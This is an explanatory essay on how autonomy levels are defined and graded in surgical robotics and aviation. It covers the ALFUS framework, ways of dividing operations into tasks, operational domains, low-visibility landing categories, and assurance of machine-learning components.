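# Autonomy levels in surgical robotics and aviation, and what they offer AI systems

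## What an autonomy level describes

An autonomy level is a step on an ordered scale of how much work a machine does without people. Aviation, surgical robotics, car making and the armed forces all have such scales. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has three levels for artificial intelligence in aviation: assistance to people, cooperation with people and "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026).

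An autonomy level is usually a single digit, which is much of its appeal. But the digit means little unless the reader knows which work it refers to, where the machine does that work and what people still have to do. Surgery and aviation are good fields for studying this problem because in both, a machine does work that can kill someone, alongside a highly trained person who is supposed to be able to take over.

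### The basic terms

The examples used here are an imagined robot that mills a cavity for a hip implant in a patient's thigh bone, and the automatic landing system of an airliner. Neither example describes a particular product.

Automation is the use of a machine to carry out a function that a person would otherwise carry out. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its human factors design standard, gives nearly the same definition. A surgical robot does the cutting that a surgeon would do with hand tools, and an automatic landing system moves the controls that a pilot would move. The machine doesn't have to be clever, so a kitchen timer also counts as automation.

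*Autonomy* is a system's ability to sense, plan, decide and act towards goals that people have assigned to it. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, 2008), a US government vocabulary for robots and drones, lists more abilities but also specifies that people assign the goals. A milling robot that replays a fixed cutting path is highly automated but has very little autonomy. It would have more if it measured the bone as it cut, detected that the leg had shifted and planned a new path. A landing system that follows a radio beam to the runway also has little autonomy. Inside Unmanned Systems' *EASA Discusses Autonomous Operations in New Artificial Intelligence Paper* describes a more autonomous aircraft system that carries out a plan, detects obstacles in the aircraft's path by lidar (ranging with laser light) and reacts to them.

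People often take "autonomy" to mean more than engineers intend. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by advisers to the US Department of Defense, called for wider use of autonomy in military missions. FAS's *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*, a notice of that report, explained that this meant automating a particular function within programmed limits, not "computers making independent decisions and taking uncontrolled action".

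An autonomy level grades a *function*, a bounded piece of work such as milling the cavity for a hip implant or landing an aircraft. A whole hip operation is too broad to grade at once because the surgeon still makes the incision, seats the implant and closes the wound. A whole flight is also too broad, since an aircraft may land itself but leave the taxiing to the crew. The term "a Level 3 robot" is therefore imprecise unless it is accompanied by the function the robot is performing.

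The *operational domain* is the set of declared conditions within which developers intend a system to work and have shown that it does. For the milling robot, these might be an adult patient, a recent scan, a leg clamped to the table and no old metal in the bone. For the landing system, they might be a runway with the right radio equipment and a crosswind below a stated limit. The autonomy level does not apply outside those conditions, because nobody has evidence for it there. Defining such a domain is difficult. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), Werner, Stefani and Christensen of the German Aerospace Center write that EASA's approach to certifying AI depends on these definitions, but that developers get no further guidance on how to produce them. They propose a method of their own.

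The *supervisor* is the person responsible for watching a system and stepping in when needed, such as a surgeon or pilot. Huang uses the term more narrowly, for someone who follows the progress of one or more robots at the level of the whole mission and can send in an operator to deal with trouble directly. A surgeon or airline pilot will usually do both jobs, and Huang allows one person to hold several roles.

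An *override* is the supervisor's ability to stop the system or replace its action at any moment. For example, the surgeon can stop the cutter by lifting a foot from a pedal, and the flight crew in the obstacle-detection example can override or disconnect the system.

A *fallback* is what brings the situation to a safe state when the system fails or leaves its operational domain. An override can stop a system without doing this. Huang defines an emergency stop as an operator's command that immediately cuts power to everything that moves, takes precedence over all other controls and stays in force until the operator resets the machine. That suits a ground robot, but Huang notes that an unmanned aircraft may have such a stop only while it is on the ground and needs explicit emergency procedures in the air. One such procedure is automatic return to base after a loss of communications, which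 the Defense Science Board counted among the proven capabilities that the US military underused. For the airliner, the fallback is to break off the approach and climb away with the pilots flying. In surgery, stopping the cutter is safe for the moment, but the patient is still under anaesthetic with a half-milled bone, so the fallback has to include a surgeon who has the hand instruments ready and knows how to finish without the robot.

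### Why human involvement is not enough

A system's autonomy level should depend on more than how little people do, Huang, Messina and Albus (2007) argue in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*. They give the example of a washing machine, which needs no one during a wash cycle, yet nobody calls it highly autonomous for that reason. If human involvement were all that counted, the washing machine would rank above a rescue robot that finds its own way through rubble and occasionally asks its operator for advice.

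The count doesn't reflect how easy the washing machine's job is. The machine runs a short, fixed sequence in a closed drum, after somebody has sorted the clothes and picked the programme. It can then run unattended because little can happen that would require a person.

The three authors describe a system by what they call its "contextual autonomous capability", which has three parts, each rated separately. Mission complexity is how difficult the work is, including how many subtasks it has, how precise they must be and how much planning they take. Environmental complexity is how difficult the surroundings are, including how fast they change and how hard they are to sense. Human independence is how far the system can do its task without human planning, approval or intervention. The washing machine scores high on human independence and close to the bottom on the other two. The imagined milling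 robot does exacting work in surroundings that the surgical team has made simple by clamping the leg and scanning the bone beforehand. The landing system's surroundings cannot be controlled in this way, and gusts and a wet runway count towards its environmental rating.

The ALFUS terminology does not quite fit the washing machine example. At the first meeting of the group behind the framework, "level of autonomy" meant all three parts together. The group later used that phrase for human independence alone and renamed the whole. Under the later definition, the washing machine does have a high level of autonomy, and only its mission and environment ratings are low. Participants evidently noticed the problem, because they often asked at meetings whether an ant has the same level as a fully autonomous vehicle. The 2007 volume leaves the question open, but concedes that on one global scale both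 might rank at the top for independence while differing in mission and environment. An ALFUS level of autonomy given without the other two ratings is therefore hardly more informative than the simple count it was supposed to improve on.

### Where the framework came from

ALFUS stands for Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems. By 2003 several US bodies, including the Air Force Research Laboratory, the Army Science Board and NASA, had produced or begun their own descriptions of autonomy levels, and they wanted a common one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held the first workshop on July 18, 2003. It was attended by people from more than 20 government organisations, with experience of unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles, boats and submarines. *Toward a Generic Model for Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS)* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2003) already treated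 task complexity, environmental complexity and human involvement as separate factors. It also included a set of "quality factors", which did not become a fourth rating.

In 2004 the group brought in the US Army's Future Combat Systems programme, which then had the largest family of military robots expected to gain autonomy and needed definitions for its engineering requirements. As a result, the list of factors that make a mission complex includes adversaries, rules of engagement and ammunition management. Huang and colleagues say that other fields will have their own considerations.

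The ALFUS framework volume came out in December 2007, after seventeen workshops, and the group still presented it as a first version. Many of the scales are missing. For one of the main environmental measures, the entry under "scale" is "to be defined". The rate at which surroundings change is rated none, slow, medium or fast, with no figures attached, and the operator's mental workload is rated low, medium or high, with no agreed boundaries between the levels. A team that wants numbers from ALFUS has to write much of the scale itself.

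ALFUS defines an unmanned system as one with no human operator aboard its principal components, so a crewed airliner falls outside the definition. A surgical robot could fall inside it, and the volume names medicine as an area of application, but its worked discussions are about defence, manufacturing, rescue, border security and bomb disposal. The three questions carry over well enough to the cockpit and the operating theatre, but the military scales under them would need rewriting.

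### Three uses of a level

People use levels for three different jobs: specifying a design, regulating it, and telling users what is expected of them.

Designers want help dividing work between people and machines. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered their scheme as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They argued that the choice matters because automation changes the work people do rather than just reducing it. Huang and colleagues likewise want buyers to be able to state the minimum level a new vehicle must reach.

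People disagree about whether levels are useful for this. The Defense Science Board reviewed many studies of autonomy levels that the Department of Defense had paid for and found them "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process". It objected that levels direct attention to the computer, when the result depends on how the computer and its operator work together. It also objected that levels wrongly suggest that intelligence comes in discrete steps and that a class of vehicles can stay on one step for an entire mission. In a briefing on its report, the Board recommended abandoning the effort to define levels. It wanted designers to assign each cognitive function explicitly to the human or the computer, and to accept that the assignment may change between phases of a mission.

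This is a strong objection to any scale that gives a whole vehicle one number. It is weaker against a grade that covers a single function in a declared domain and specifies the supervisor's part. But a designer who has defined all of these has already done most of what the Board asked for, and the level is mainly a record of that work.

A regulator, by contrast, needs a boundary at which extra duties begin. When EASA published its guidance for Level 1 and Level 2 AI, it announced that a rulemaking task would turn the guidance into generic rules and accepted ways of complying with them, adapted to each part of aviation. If that happens, the level will help determine what a developer has to prove. A vague boundary between two levels would then cost someone money or let a weak product through.

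For users, a level has to answer a simpler question, which is what they must do while the system is on. The scale for cars can fail to answer it. SAE International, an engineering society, created the scale's six levels, from 0 to 5, to give engineers a common vocabulary. *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems*, from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), explains that a car at Level 1 can keep itself centred in its lane or control its speed and following distance. At Level 2 it does both at once. The driver must supervise the whole time at both levels. At Level 3 the car drives itself within its operational domain, and the driver may stop watching the road but must take over when the car signals. The border between Levels 2 and 3 is clear to an engineer, but a driver can't tell from the numbers alone that it determines whether looking away is allowed.

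In a 2022 online survey of 4,000 US vehicle owners by the market research firm J.D. Power, respondents used the same three terms ("assisted driving", "driver assistance" and "semi-autonomous") for Level 2 and Level 3, according to IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Tech Confuses Consumers* (2022). The driver's duty to watch the road changes between these two levels, though the survey's findings on terms don't show how many people would take their eyes off the road in a Level 2 car. In *Consumer Confusion with Levels of Vehicle Automation*, Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues proposed a separate set of categories for consumers and ran surveys to compare how accurately people interpreted those categories and the SAE levels. Pilots and surgeons get far more training than drivers do, so they are less likely to be confused in this way, but a surgeon still couldn't tell from a "Level 2" label alone whether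 it is safe to look away from the milling robot's cutter.

Grading a function so that the result can be put to any of these uses takes several steps, in this order:

1. Divide the work into tasks and rate their difficulty.
2. Describe the environment and set the limits of the operational domain.
3. Rate how much the system depends on people.
4. Combine the three ratings into a level.
5. Place the function on the scale of its own field, surgical or aeronautical.
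6. Derive the safety requirements from the grade.
7. Check that the supervisor can really do what the grade assumes.

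## Dividing the work into tasks and rating their difficulty

A level applies to one function, so grading starts with choosing which of a machine's functions to grade. These functions usually depend on people to different degrees. An airliner with an automatic landing system may also have an autopilot for cruise, automatic brakes and a weather radar that the pilots have to interpret. Huang and colleagues allow a team to apply ALFUS levels to a single task, a subsystem or an entire control system, but they don't settle how these levels relate. One idea was to average the levels of all the missions a vehicle performs. That might mean breaking down every mission in every environment, which they thought would take an enormous amount of work.

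The level of a function can also change while the function is running. Teams mostly use ALFUS levels in a *nominal* sense, to describe a task or system in general. The *instantaneous* level is the level at a given moment, and it varies with conditions. A landing system may nominally fly the whole approach by itself, but if a gust pushes the aircraft off the radio beam and the pilots take over, the system's independence is zero for the rest of that landing. In 2007 the ALFUS group had still not settled how to define the two senses. The distinction partly answers the Defense Science Board's complaint that vehicles don't stay at one level for an entire mission, since a nominal level doesn't imply that they do. But a pilot or surgeon who relies on a nominal level also needs a list of the situations in which the system hands control back.

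### Dividing an operation

Gallbladder removal is one of the most common operations, and researchers have broken it down in great detail. The gallbladder is a small sac under the liver that stores bile. A short tube, the cystic duct, connects it to the main bile duct, and the cystic artery supplies it with blood. In the usual keyhole operation, the surgeon works through small cuts with a camera and long instruments. They free the duct and the artery from the surrounding tissue, close both with clips and cut them, then peel the gallbladder off the liver and take it out.

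A US society of endoscopic surgeons, SAGES, has agreed on four sizes of unit for describing operations. *Automated Operative Phase and Step Recognition in Vestibular Schwannoma Surgery* lists them: a phase is a major event, a step achieves one surgical objective, a task is a part of a step, and an action is often a single motion. Mlambo, Shields and colleagues (2025), in *A Standardized Temporal Segmentation Framework and Annotation Resource Library in Robotic Surgery*, adapted this scheme for robotic operations. The group includes staff of Intuitive Surgical, which makes the da Vinci robot. With their scheme, gallbladder removal divides as follows:

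1. Take one phase, such as dissection, in which the surgeon separates tissues.
2. Divide it into steps. Dissection has two: clearing Calot's triangle, the area that contains the duct and artery, and separating the gallbladder from the liver.
3. Divide a step into tasks. Clearing the triangle consists of freeing the duct, freeing the artery and detaching the lower third of the gallbladder.
4. Divide a task into single movements, if the purpose requires it.

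Mlambo and colleagues left out the fourth stage because single gestures take a lot of effort to label and mean little on their own. Other researchers do work at that scale. *TRCoRSurg* (2026), a paper on software that recognises surgical actions, describes a set of 45 videos of gallbladder surgery in which each action combines an instrument, a verb and a target, such as a grasper pulling back the gallbladder. The set uses 100 of the 900 possible combinations of its 6 instruments, 10 verbs and 15 targets.

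Each unit also needs boundaries. Mlambo and colleagues give every unit an objective, a name that includes an action, and a start and stop that an observer can find on the video. For example, the separation step begins when a dissecting tool first touches the gallbladder "with the intent to dissect" it off the liver. Observers still have to use some judgement, because the video doesn't record intent. Huang and colleagues similarly want every task to have clear starting, intermediate and final states, and its subtasks together to complete it. Without these boundaries, a team couldn't tell when a robot took over or whether it finished.

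The same operation can be divided into different numbers of phases. *Automated analysis of intraoperative phase in laparoscopic cholecystectomy* divides gallbladder removal into five phases, *Impact of data on generalization of AI for surgical intelligence applications* into seven, and *Artificial intelligence for phase recognition in complex laparoscopic cholecystectomy* into eight. The list of eight has a separate phase for cleaning up and stopping bleeding, so a robot that stopped bleeding would perform most of that phase. The list of five doesn't mention either task, so the robot's work wouldn't appear on it.

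### Dividing a flight

A flight divides by time into taxi, take-off, climb, cruise, descent, approach and landing. Within each phase, several functions run at the same time: steering, setting engine thrust, talking to air traffic controllers, looking out for other aircraft and monitoring the aircraft's own systems. Huang and colleagues allow for both kinds of division, calling the division into successive steps "temporal" and the division among the parts of a system that do the work "spatial".

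For an airliner, it is useful to define each task as one function in one phase of flight. An autopilot may steer during both cruise and landing, but landing requires more precision because the aircraft must stay on a runway perhaps 45 metres wide rather than within a wide corridor of air. Landing can be divided further into following a radio beam down, raising the nose just before touchdown, keeping to the centreline and braking. A system that does all of this and one that leaves the braking to the pilots could both be called "automatic landing".

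Huang and colleagues recommend dividing work roughly as people already divide it, so that the operator can follow what the machine is doing and step in. In driving, "turn right" is a sensible task, and setting the steering angle belongs a level below. They also advise against treating perception as a separate task when it only supports the machine's movements. That rule suits a robot vehicle, but a team grading cockpit automation would have to relax it, because some aircraft functions, such as traffic warnings, only inform the crew.

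### How the size of the unit changes the grade

Levels of autonomy in surgical robotics depend on what counts as one task. In *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues describe a Level 2 robot as one that carries out a single task without understanding the full surgical plan. At Level 3 it can adjust the plan locally and choose the next task, and at Level 4 it devises a plan and carries out a sequence of tasks. They note that nobody has clearly mapped these levels to specific surgical functions. This matters because Mlambo and colleagues sometimes treat clipping and cutting the duct and artery as one task and sometimes as two, depending on the surgeon's approach. A robot that did both would be performing a single task if they are counted together and a sequence of tasks if they are counted separately.

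The same robot can rate at the top of the ALFUS scale or near the bottom, depending on whether the task being rated is one step or the whole operation. Alvarez Tiburcio, Gonzalez Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Safety and Errors in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, timed 106 keyhole gallbladder removals in Veracruz, Mexico. The average operation took 53.7 minutes, of which clipping and cutting the duct and artery took 7.7. Suppose a robot did this step by itself at the same speed and the surgeon steered it by hand for everything else. If watching doesn't count as interaction, the surgeon interacts with the robot for 0% of the step and 86% of the operation. One ALFUS measure of human independence is the share of time people spend interacting with the machine. The framework's provisional table puts a share near zero at the top level, 10, and a share of 66% to 95% in the lowest band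 above remote control.

A developer can get a high rating for independence by choosing a small enough unit of work, such as closing one clip, but that unit will get a low rating for complexity. A grade for a small unit should include that unit's share of the whole job.

### The ALFUS measures of mission complexity

ALFUS lists many measures of mission complexity. The table gives the main ones, with an assessment of how far a team can count each.

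| Measure | What the team records | Count or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of decomposition | Number of levels, subtasks and basic skills | A count, once everyone accepts the same division |
| Decisions and their coupling | Possible states and the transitions between them, size of the tree of choices, tasks running at once | A count for a program with listed states, mostly judgement for a surgeon |
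| Precision and time limits | How finely the task must be controlled in space and time | A measurement |
| Knowledge required | Number of kinds of knowledge, such as maps or physics, and confidence in each | Partly a count, but the boundaries between kinds are a matter of judgement |
| Planning during the task | Share of the mission done without a prior plan, and quality against an operator's plan | A percentage for the share, judgement for the quality |
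| Collaboration | A range from none to joint work on the whole mission | Judgement, apart from counts of data channels and exchanges |

Coupling means that one decision restricts later ones. After cutting a duct, a surgeon can't reconsider which one to cut, so that choice affects the rest of the operation far more than the choice of where to hold the gallbladder. A simple count of decisions would give both the same weight.

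Even the counts depend on how an operation is divided. Alvarez Tiburcio and colleagues assessed 3,180 steps in their 106 operations, or 30 each, and found errors in 22% of the steps. Tang and Cuschieri (2020), in *Objective assessment of surgical operative performance by observational clinical human reliability analysis*, review a 2004 study that counted 38,062 movements in 200 gallbladder removals, or about 190 each, with errors equal to 6% of movements. Both teams used the same general method, known as OCHRA, to find errors on video. The surgeons and the definitions of an error also differed, so the unit doesn't explain the whole gap, but the two percentages can't be compared directly because one is based on steps and the other on movements.

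ALFUS then combines the scores. In Huang and colleagues' example, a reconnaissance vehicle's move to a safe observation point scores 6 on one measure, with a weight of 1, and 8 on another, with a weight of 1.2. The composite is (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8. The formula divides by the number of measures; dividing by the sum of the weights would give 7.1. It can also exceed the ten-point scale, since two scores of 10, both weighted 1.2, give 12. The group hadn't decided whether weights should add up to a fixed number, and for the time being allowed only weights of zero and one. It also recognised that an average can mislead. A robot that perceives its surroundings poorly can't carry out elaborate manoeuvres, however well it scores on them, so the lower score should count.

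### Difficulty and harm

People call a task difficult when humans do it badly, when machines do it badly, or when failure would be a disaster. These three kinds of difficulty need separate ratings because a task is often difficult in one sense but not another.

Landing in thick fog is close to impossible for a pilot who needs to see the runway, but an automatic system that follows a radio beam doesn't need to see it. Taxiing to the gate on a clear day is routine for the same pilot, but a machine would have to read signs, notice a baggage truck in the way and understand the ground crew's hand signals.

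The ALFUS group disagreed about whether mission complexity depends on who does the work. Some members held that it does, because people and machines do a job differently and so it breaks down into different tasks. Others replied that the mission's requirements are the same whoever carries it out. The fog example supports both views, because the requirement to touch down on the runway stays the same while the work needed to meet it changes. Anyone rating a task's difficulty for automation therefore has to state whether the rating is for a person or a machine.

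Measures of human skill don't solve this problem. Nagy and Haidegger (2022), in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, point out that researchers check such measures against a surgeon's years of practice or number of operations, neither of which applies to a robot. A long completion time can also be a sign of hesitation in a person, while a machine's completion time is less closely tied to the quality of its work.

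The harm a task can cause is also separate from its difficulty. Closing a clip takes little dexterity, but a surgeon who mistakes the main bile duct for the cystic duct and clips it can injure the patient badly. Alvarez Tiburcio and colleagues cite a rate of 0.3% to 0.7% for bile duct injuries. Counting errors doesn't show where this danger lies. The 705 errors in their study were spread almost evenly over the three main parts of the operation (231, 237 and 237). *3D laparoscopy does not reduce operative duration or errors*, a randomised trial, also found no significant difference in error counts between the three parts. Yet Tang and Cuschieri list clearing Calot's triangle as a "hazard zone", a part of an operation where major errors are most common. Their method separates consequential errors, which the surgeon has to correct, from those that could have done damage but didn't.

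None of the 106 Mexican patients suffered a bile duct injury. Alvarez Tiburcio and colleagues suggest that safe practice and good decisions may have made up for the technical errors. They may be right, but at the rates they cite, 106 operations would result in fewer than one injury on average anyway.

ALFUS includes "safety and risk levels" in its measures of task complexity, which mixes harm with difficulty. An easy but dangerous task could then score the same as a hard but harmless one, although the first needs safeguards and the second needs a more capable machine. It is better to rate harm on a separate scale, as safety engineers do.

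### A difficulty scale for surgical tasks

Nagy and Haidegger adapted ALFUS to surgery. They split an existing five-step scale of clinical realism, which combined the task and its surroundings, into two scales. They rate task complexity by whether the task is a training exercise or real surgery, and by how much awareness of the situation it requires, from perceiving the surroundings to understanding the current situation to predicting what will happen next.

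| Level | Kind of task | Awareness required | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple training | None, or perception | Moving objects between pegs |
| 2 | Advanced training | Understanding or prediction | The same exercise with rings to swap |
| 3 | Simple surgery | None, or perception | Removing damaged tissue |
| 4 | Advanced surgery | Understanding | Stitching |
| 5 | Complex surgery | Prediction, with clinical and anatomical knowledge | Stopping acute bleeding |

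Unlike ALFUS, the scale has no entry for harm, but it still measures more than difficulty. A Level 2 exercise may require a robot to predict what will happen, and a Level 3 operation may require no awareness at all, yet the operation ranks higher because it is real surgery. A robot that could perform the operation might therefore fail the exercise.

The level also depends on how the team describes the task. A robot that closes a clip on a duct the surgeon has pointed out would probably belong at Level 3. If it had to find the duct itself in inflamed tissue, it would need anatomical knowledge and would move towards Level 5, even though the final movement of the clip is the same.

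## Describing the environment and its limits

Inflamed tissue around a duct is part of the robot's surroundings, but it also changes the difficulty of the task. Huang and colleagues had trouble separating the environment from the mission. A tree is part of the environment, but it is also part of the mission for a vehicle that has to drive around it. The ALFUS group considered merging the environment and mission ratings but kept them separate, mainly so that nobody would forget either one.

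A team can either rate how complex the environment is, as ALFUS does, or declare limits and forbid the machine to operate outside them, as in airline landings in fog.

### Rating complexity by counting choices

The main ALFUS measure of environmental complexity is the *solution ratio*, the number of choices open to a robot divided by the number of correct ones. Suppose a rescue robot in a collapsed building has 20 possible moves, and 5 of them would take it towards a victim without trapping the robot. The complexity is 20 / 5 = 4. In an empty field all 20 moves would be correct, so the ratio would be 1, the lowest it can be. If no moves are correct, Huang and colleagues treat the environment as infinitely complex. A robot that has broken down has no possible moves, so its ratio is 0/0, which they leave undefined.

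The ratio doesn't reflect how hard a correct choice is to carry out. A vehicle crossing a narrow bridge has one possible route, which is also the correct one, so the ratio is 1, the same as in the empty field. Huang and colleagues therefore add a scale of clearance, which runs from open ground to a bridge narrower than the vehicle. Their example of a "highly restrictive" bridge is 5% wider than the vehicle, which leaves 5 centimetres on each side of a vehicle 2 metres wide. They don't explain how to combine this scale with the ratio.

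They present this approach as independent of the system, but the correct moves depend on the machine. As they note elsewhere, a large vehicle can cross a ditch that would stop a small one but is too wide for some bridges the small one can cross.

To score a whole mission, the team has to divide the area into spaces of a set size, find the ratio in each and accumulate the results, but there are no guidelines yet on how big the spaces should be. If "accumulate" means "add", a drive across ten empty fields would score 10, while the single space in the collapsed building would score only 4.

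The framework's summary table also uses the inverse ratio, correct choices divided by possible ones. By that measure the collapsed building scores 5 / 20 = 0.25, and the most complex environments have the lowest values. Anyone who combines the table with the earlier definition could rank an empty field as the hardest environment. Neither 4 nor 0.25 can be converted to an ALFUS level, because the table describes the ratio only as high, mid, low or lowest.

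A solution ratio describes one moment, so ALFUS has separate measures for change and for observability. The measure of change covers how fast conditions vary, by how much and in what pattern. Road traffic may follow a pattern that a machine can learn to predict, whereas a battlefield can change at random. Some changes, such as nightfall, come from outside, and the robot causes others, for instance by raising dust that hides the road. Observability is how many features of the surroundings the robot can recognise, and how accurately.

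Before settling on these general measures, the group tried to list everything that makes an environment difficult, from soil type to the number of obstacles per square kilometre. But these factors affect each other. Clay may be easy to drive on until heavy rain makes it almost impassable for a light vehicle, so separate scores for soil and weather would not reflect the danger.

### Landing in low visibility

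Aviation doesn't try to score how complex fog is. The international categories for landing use two quantities that a crew can check. *Decision height* is the height above the runway at which the pilots must either see enough of the runway or its lights to continue, or break off the approach. *Runway visual range* is how far a pilot on the centreline can see the runway's markings or lights, and instruments beside the runway usually measure it. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, defines the categories as follows:

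| Category | Decision height | Runway visual range |
|---|---|---|
| I | 60 m (200 ft) or higher | At least 550 m, or a general visibility of at least 800 m |
| II | Below 60 m but not below 30 m (100 ft) | At least 300 m |
| III | Below 30 m, or none | Below 300 m, or no limit |

EASA's *AMC & GM to Part-SPA* (2022) defines low-visibility conditions as a runway visual range below 550 metres, and airlines need a specific approval to make approaches in them. An airliner approaching at 140 knots covers 550 metres in less than eight seconds.

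Each category places demands on the aircraft, the runway and the crew. In Category I, the pilots can follow the radio beam down and land by hand. Category II requires more precise guidance and a radio altimeter, which measures the height above the ground directly. In Category III, an automatic system normally lands the aircraft. The runway needs a more reliable beam, more lights and backup power that starts quickly. Controllers keep vehicles and other aircraft away from the beam's antennas, because a large metal object nearby can bend the signal. The crew need training for these approaches, including simulator practice in handling failures.

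*AMC5 SPA.LVO.100 Low visibility operations*, guidance from the UK Civil Aviation Authority, limits the decision height in Category III operations to the lowest that the aircraft's flight manual, the landing aid and the crew's qualification all allow. An airline that buys a better autopilot therefore can't use a lower decision height until the runway's landing aid and the crew also qualify for it.

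Better equipment of one kind can sometimes make up for a lack of another. A variant of Category II allows landings on runways without the full lighting, but the UK CAA's *AMC4 SPA.LVO.100 Low visibility operations* requires the beam on those runways to meet class II/D/2. The three parts of the code describe the beam's accuracy, how far along the runway it stays accurate, and how dependable the signal is.

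Category III used to have three subdivisions. According to Sassofia (2023), an aviation training company that reproduces EASA's guidance, IIIA required a visual range of at least 175 metres and IIIB at least 50 metres, while IIIC had no minimum. The current classification drops these subdivisions, although some flight manuals still use the old terms. The minimum now depends on the aircraft's equipment and the airline's approval, but European rules never allow less than 75 metres. Regulators have replaced finer levels with individually declared limits, which suggests that such limits serve most of the same purposes better.

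### Failures close to the ground

Part of an automatic landing system can fail even when visibility is within the system's limits. An airliner on a normal descent at 140 knots loses about 12 feet of height a second, so at 100 feet it is roughly eight seconds from the runway. If a part fails at that height, what happens next depends on the system's redundancy.

A *fail-passive* system disconnects after a failure and leaves the aircraft balanced and close to its path, but it doesn't finish the landing. In a simple design, two channels independently calculate the same control commands. If they disagree, the system can't identify which is wrong, so it disconnects. A pilot then has to take over at once, either to land or to climb away. For this reason, a fail-passive landing keeps a decision height, below which the pilots should already have the runway in sight.

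A *fail-operational* system can complete the landing after a single failure. It may have three channels, so that two can outvote a faulty third, or two self-checking pairs of channels. A second failure may disconnect the system, so the manufacturer sets an *alert height*, often 100 or 200 feet. If the system loses part of its redundancy above that height, the crew break off the approach or switch to a less demanding kind of landing. Below it, they let the remaining channels finish, because a sudden change of plan that close to the ground could be more dangerous than continuing. With this redundancy, an aircraft can land without a decision height.

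European rules for landing in fog require visibility of 175 metres for a decision height of 50 feet or more. Below 50 feet they require 125 metres, or 75 metres if the manufacturer has demonstrated during certification that the aircraft can handle it. The same fog can therefore be within one aircraft's operational domain but not another's, so a crew couldn't tell from a rating of the fog alone whether they may land.

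### Bone and soft tissue

An airline has to wait for fog to clear, but a surgical team can often change the environment to suit the robot. For a robot that mills bone, the team does this in several steps:

1. Scan the bone and build a three-dimensional model of it.
2. Plan the cavity on the model, using the known shape of the implant.
3. Fix the bone to a rigid frame that is attached to the robot.
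4. Touch several points on the bone with a probe, or locate pins that a surgeon put in before the scan.
5. Calculate where the model lies relative to the robot, a step known as *registration*.

Registration works because bone keeps its shape. If *p* is a point in the scan and *q* is the same point in the robot's coordinates, then *q* = *Rp* + *t*, where *R* is a rotation and *t* is a shift. The rotation and the shift each take three numbers, so six numbers locate every point in the bone. Three points that don't lie in a line are enough to find these six numbers. Further points provide a check. If the calculation puts a fourth point 3 millimetres from where the probe finds it, something is wrong. A good match doesn't prove that the registration is accurate, especially if all the points are at one end of the bone and the cavity is at the other.

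If the bone slips in the frame, the six numbers are wrong, but a sensor can detect the movement and stop the cutter. Cutting also changes the robot's surroundings, but mostly as planned, since the plan specifies which bone to remove.

Soft tissue has no such fixed relation to a scan. The liver can move by a centimetre or more with each breath. In keyhole surgery, the team inflates the abdomen with gas, so the organs don't lie where they did in the scanner. When surgeons pull on the gallbladder to expose its duct, the duct stretches and moves. Different parts of the tissue move by different amounts, so six numbers can't describe the result, and the robot has to keep updating its map from a camera that shows only the surface. Blood from a cut may also cover the part of the surface that the robot needs to track.

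In ALFUS terms, the two environments differ mostly in change and observability. A machine can predict the pattern of breathing, but the effects of pulling and cutting depend on the robot's own actions and the patient's tissue. The solution ratio would be less useful here because a robot may have only one correct path through either material. In soft tissue, however, that path can move while the robot follows it.

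This largely explains why surgeons could automate bone milling first. A California team first used ROBODOC, a robot that mills the thigh bone for a hip implant, on a patient in 1992. Its developers could state the conditions it needed and check most of them before the cutter started. If the operating conditions for a soft-tissue robot required the same stillness, they would exclude almost every operation. ROBODOC also had a simpler goal, because it cut a cavity of known shape, while no drawing shows what a patient's tissue should look like halfway through a dissection.

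The boundary isn't strictly between bone and everything else. The brain is soft, but the skull around it is rigid, and surgeons have long used frames fixed to the skull to guide a needle to a target in the brain. When they open the skull more widely, fluid drains and the brain can shift by several millimetres, which makes the scan less reliable. A robot that cuts bone also works close to muscles and nerves. These are outside its environment only while someone holds them out of the cutter's way, so the declared conditions have to include that job.

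### Writing an operational domain

Declared limits have to be precise enough to check. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA asks developers to start with a concept of operations, which describes who will use the system, for which tasks and in what situations, including those in which the system isn't working properly. The operational domain then lists the conditions, such as weather and location, with a permitted range for each.

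EASA also wants the domain to include dependencies between conditions. For example, the developers of a hypothetical system that finds the runway with a camera might allow a visibility of 2 kilometres by day but require 5 kilometres at night if the runway lights are off. Separate ranges for visibility and time of day couldn't express this. The ALFUS group met the same difficulty with clay and rain, and writing the dependency into the limits deals with it more directly than a score would.

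EASA defines a separate domain for the learned part of the system, called the *operational design domain*. It includes conditions that matter to the software but that a pilot might never think of, such as image brightness, contrast, or blur from vibration. Developers have to trace these back to the whole system's operational domain where they can. The ranges may be narrower than the whole system's if the software performs badly near the edges. In exceptional cases, EASA also allows a range to be wider, because training on conditions beyond the permitted ones can improve performance within them.

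Werner and colleagues propose a method in which developers define the concept of operations and the operational domain and divide the system into functions before they derive the design domain. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, contrast their approach for aircraft, which starts from the data, with the approach for self-driving cars, in which developers build the domain from driving scenarios.

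### Why machine learning depends on the domain

For conventional flight software, engineers break each requirement into smaller ones until a programmer can write code for them. For the most critical software, a reviewer can then trace a line of code back to the requirement it serves. A reviewer cannot do this for a neural network, because its behaviour comes from millions of numbers adjusted during training, and none of them corresponds to a requirement such as "detect the runway in rain". EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, accepts that requirements may not fully describe such behaviour and that a model's behaviour is inseparable from its data.

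The domain therefore partly substitutes for tracing. Developers use it to decide which data to collect, then check that the training and test data represent all of it. If the domain includes snow and the data contain none, they have found a gap without understanding the network's internal workings. The evidence is still weaker than a traced requirement, because a network that performs well on a sample of snowy images may still fail on the next one.

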